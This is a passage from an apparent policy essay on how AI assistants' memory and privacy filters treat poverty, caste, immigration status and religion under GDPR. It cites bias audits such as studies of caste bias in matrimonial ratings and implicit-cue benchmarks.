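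Such notes can also start as guesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of "likely low income", a guess that an agent may carry into every later interaction. An agent could make a similar guess about Adam from his missed rent.

Poverty is not on the European list, so a company can compare answers for rich and poor users under the GDPR's ordinary rules, without needing Article 4a. This omission makes unfair treatment of poor users easier to investigate, but it also gives them less protection from it. The easier investigation doesn't help if a company tests only the traits on the list.

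Article 9 does not name caste, a hereditary social rank found mainly in South Asia, although some facts about caste might count as ethnic origin or reveal a religion. *Sima AIunty* (2026) tested how five families of models rated real matrimonial profiles when the candidate's caste and income were varied. The models rated matches within the same caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes, with an additional penalty for Dalits, the group at the bottom of the hierarchy. The models rated each match from the perspective of a bride or groom of a given caste, so the ratings may partly reflect predictions of that person's views. An assistant that presented these ratings as its own advice would still reinforce the hierarchy.

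Models can show more bias when a person's group is hinted at than when it is stated directly. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tested models with questions that gave too little information for a definite answer. With indirect cues, caste produced the strongest bias of any trait in open-weight models, with an average score of 0.60, where 0 means no bias. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. Many companies train their models to be careful when a user names a group, but that training may not help as much when the group is only implied.

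A surname can be enough to infer a person's caste. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), one model correctly identified caste for 97.3% of people in a sample where surnames often indicate it. Accuracy was much lower in Rajasthan, where names are less informative. A filter that removes the word "Dalit" but keeps the user's full name would protect people in some regions far better than in others. Related research includes *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of demographic bias in economic guidance for India.

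Immigration status is also missing from the European list. Claude never saves it, so immigrants may get advice meant for citizens, and the language of the question can make this worse. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examined 2,520 answers to public-service questions that named no country. An immigrant in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance in their first language may get a confident answer about another country's rules. No published experiment appears to have compared an assistant's replies when only the remembered immigration status changes.

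Filters may also make more mistakes for some groups. Firefox's detector for identity numbers covers only a few countries' formats, so it may miss a number from Poland or India. Information about illness or grief has no fixed format, and the overall error rates for a filter like Fence don't show whether it detects such information equally well in English and Bengali. If a filter missed 10% of sensitive notes in one language and 30% in another, sensitive notes in the second language would go unprotected three times as often, even though both groups of speakers had the same settings.

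A filter might also wrongly remove "cooks for Eid" as religious while keeping "cooks for Christmas" as a harmless preference. To check for this without collecting anyone's religion, a company could run matching notes about different holidays, languages and names through the filter and compare what it removes.
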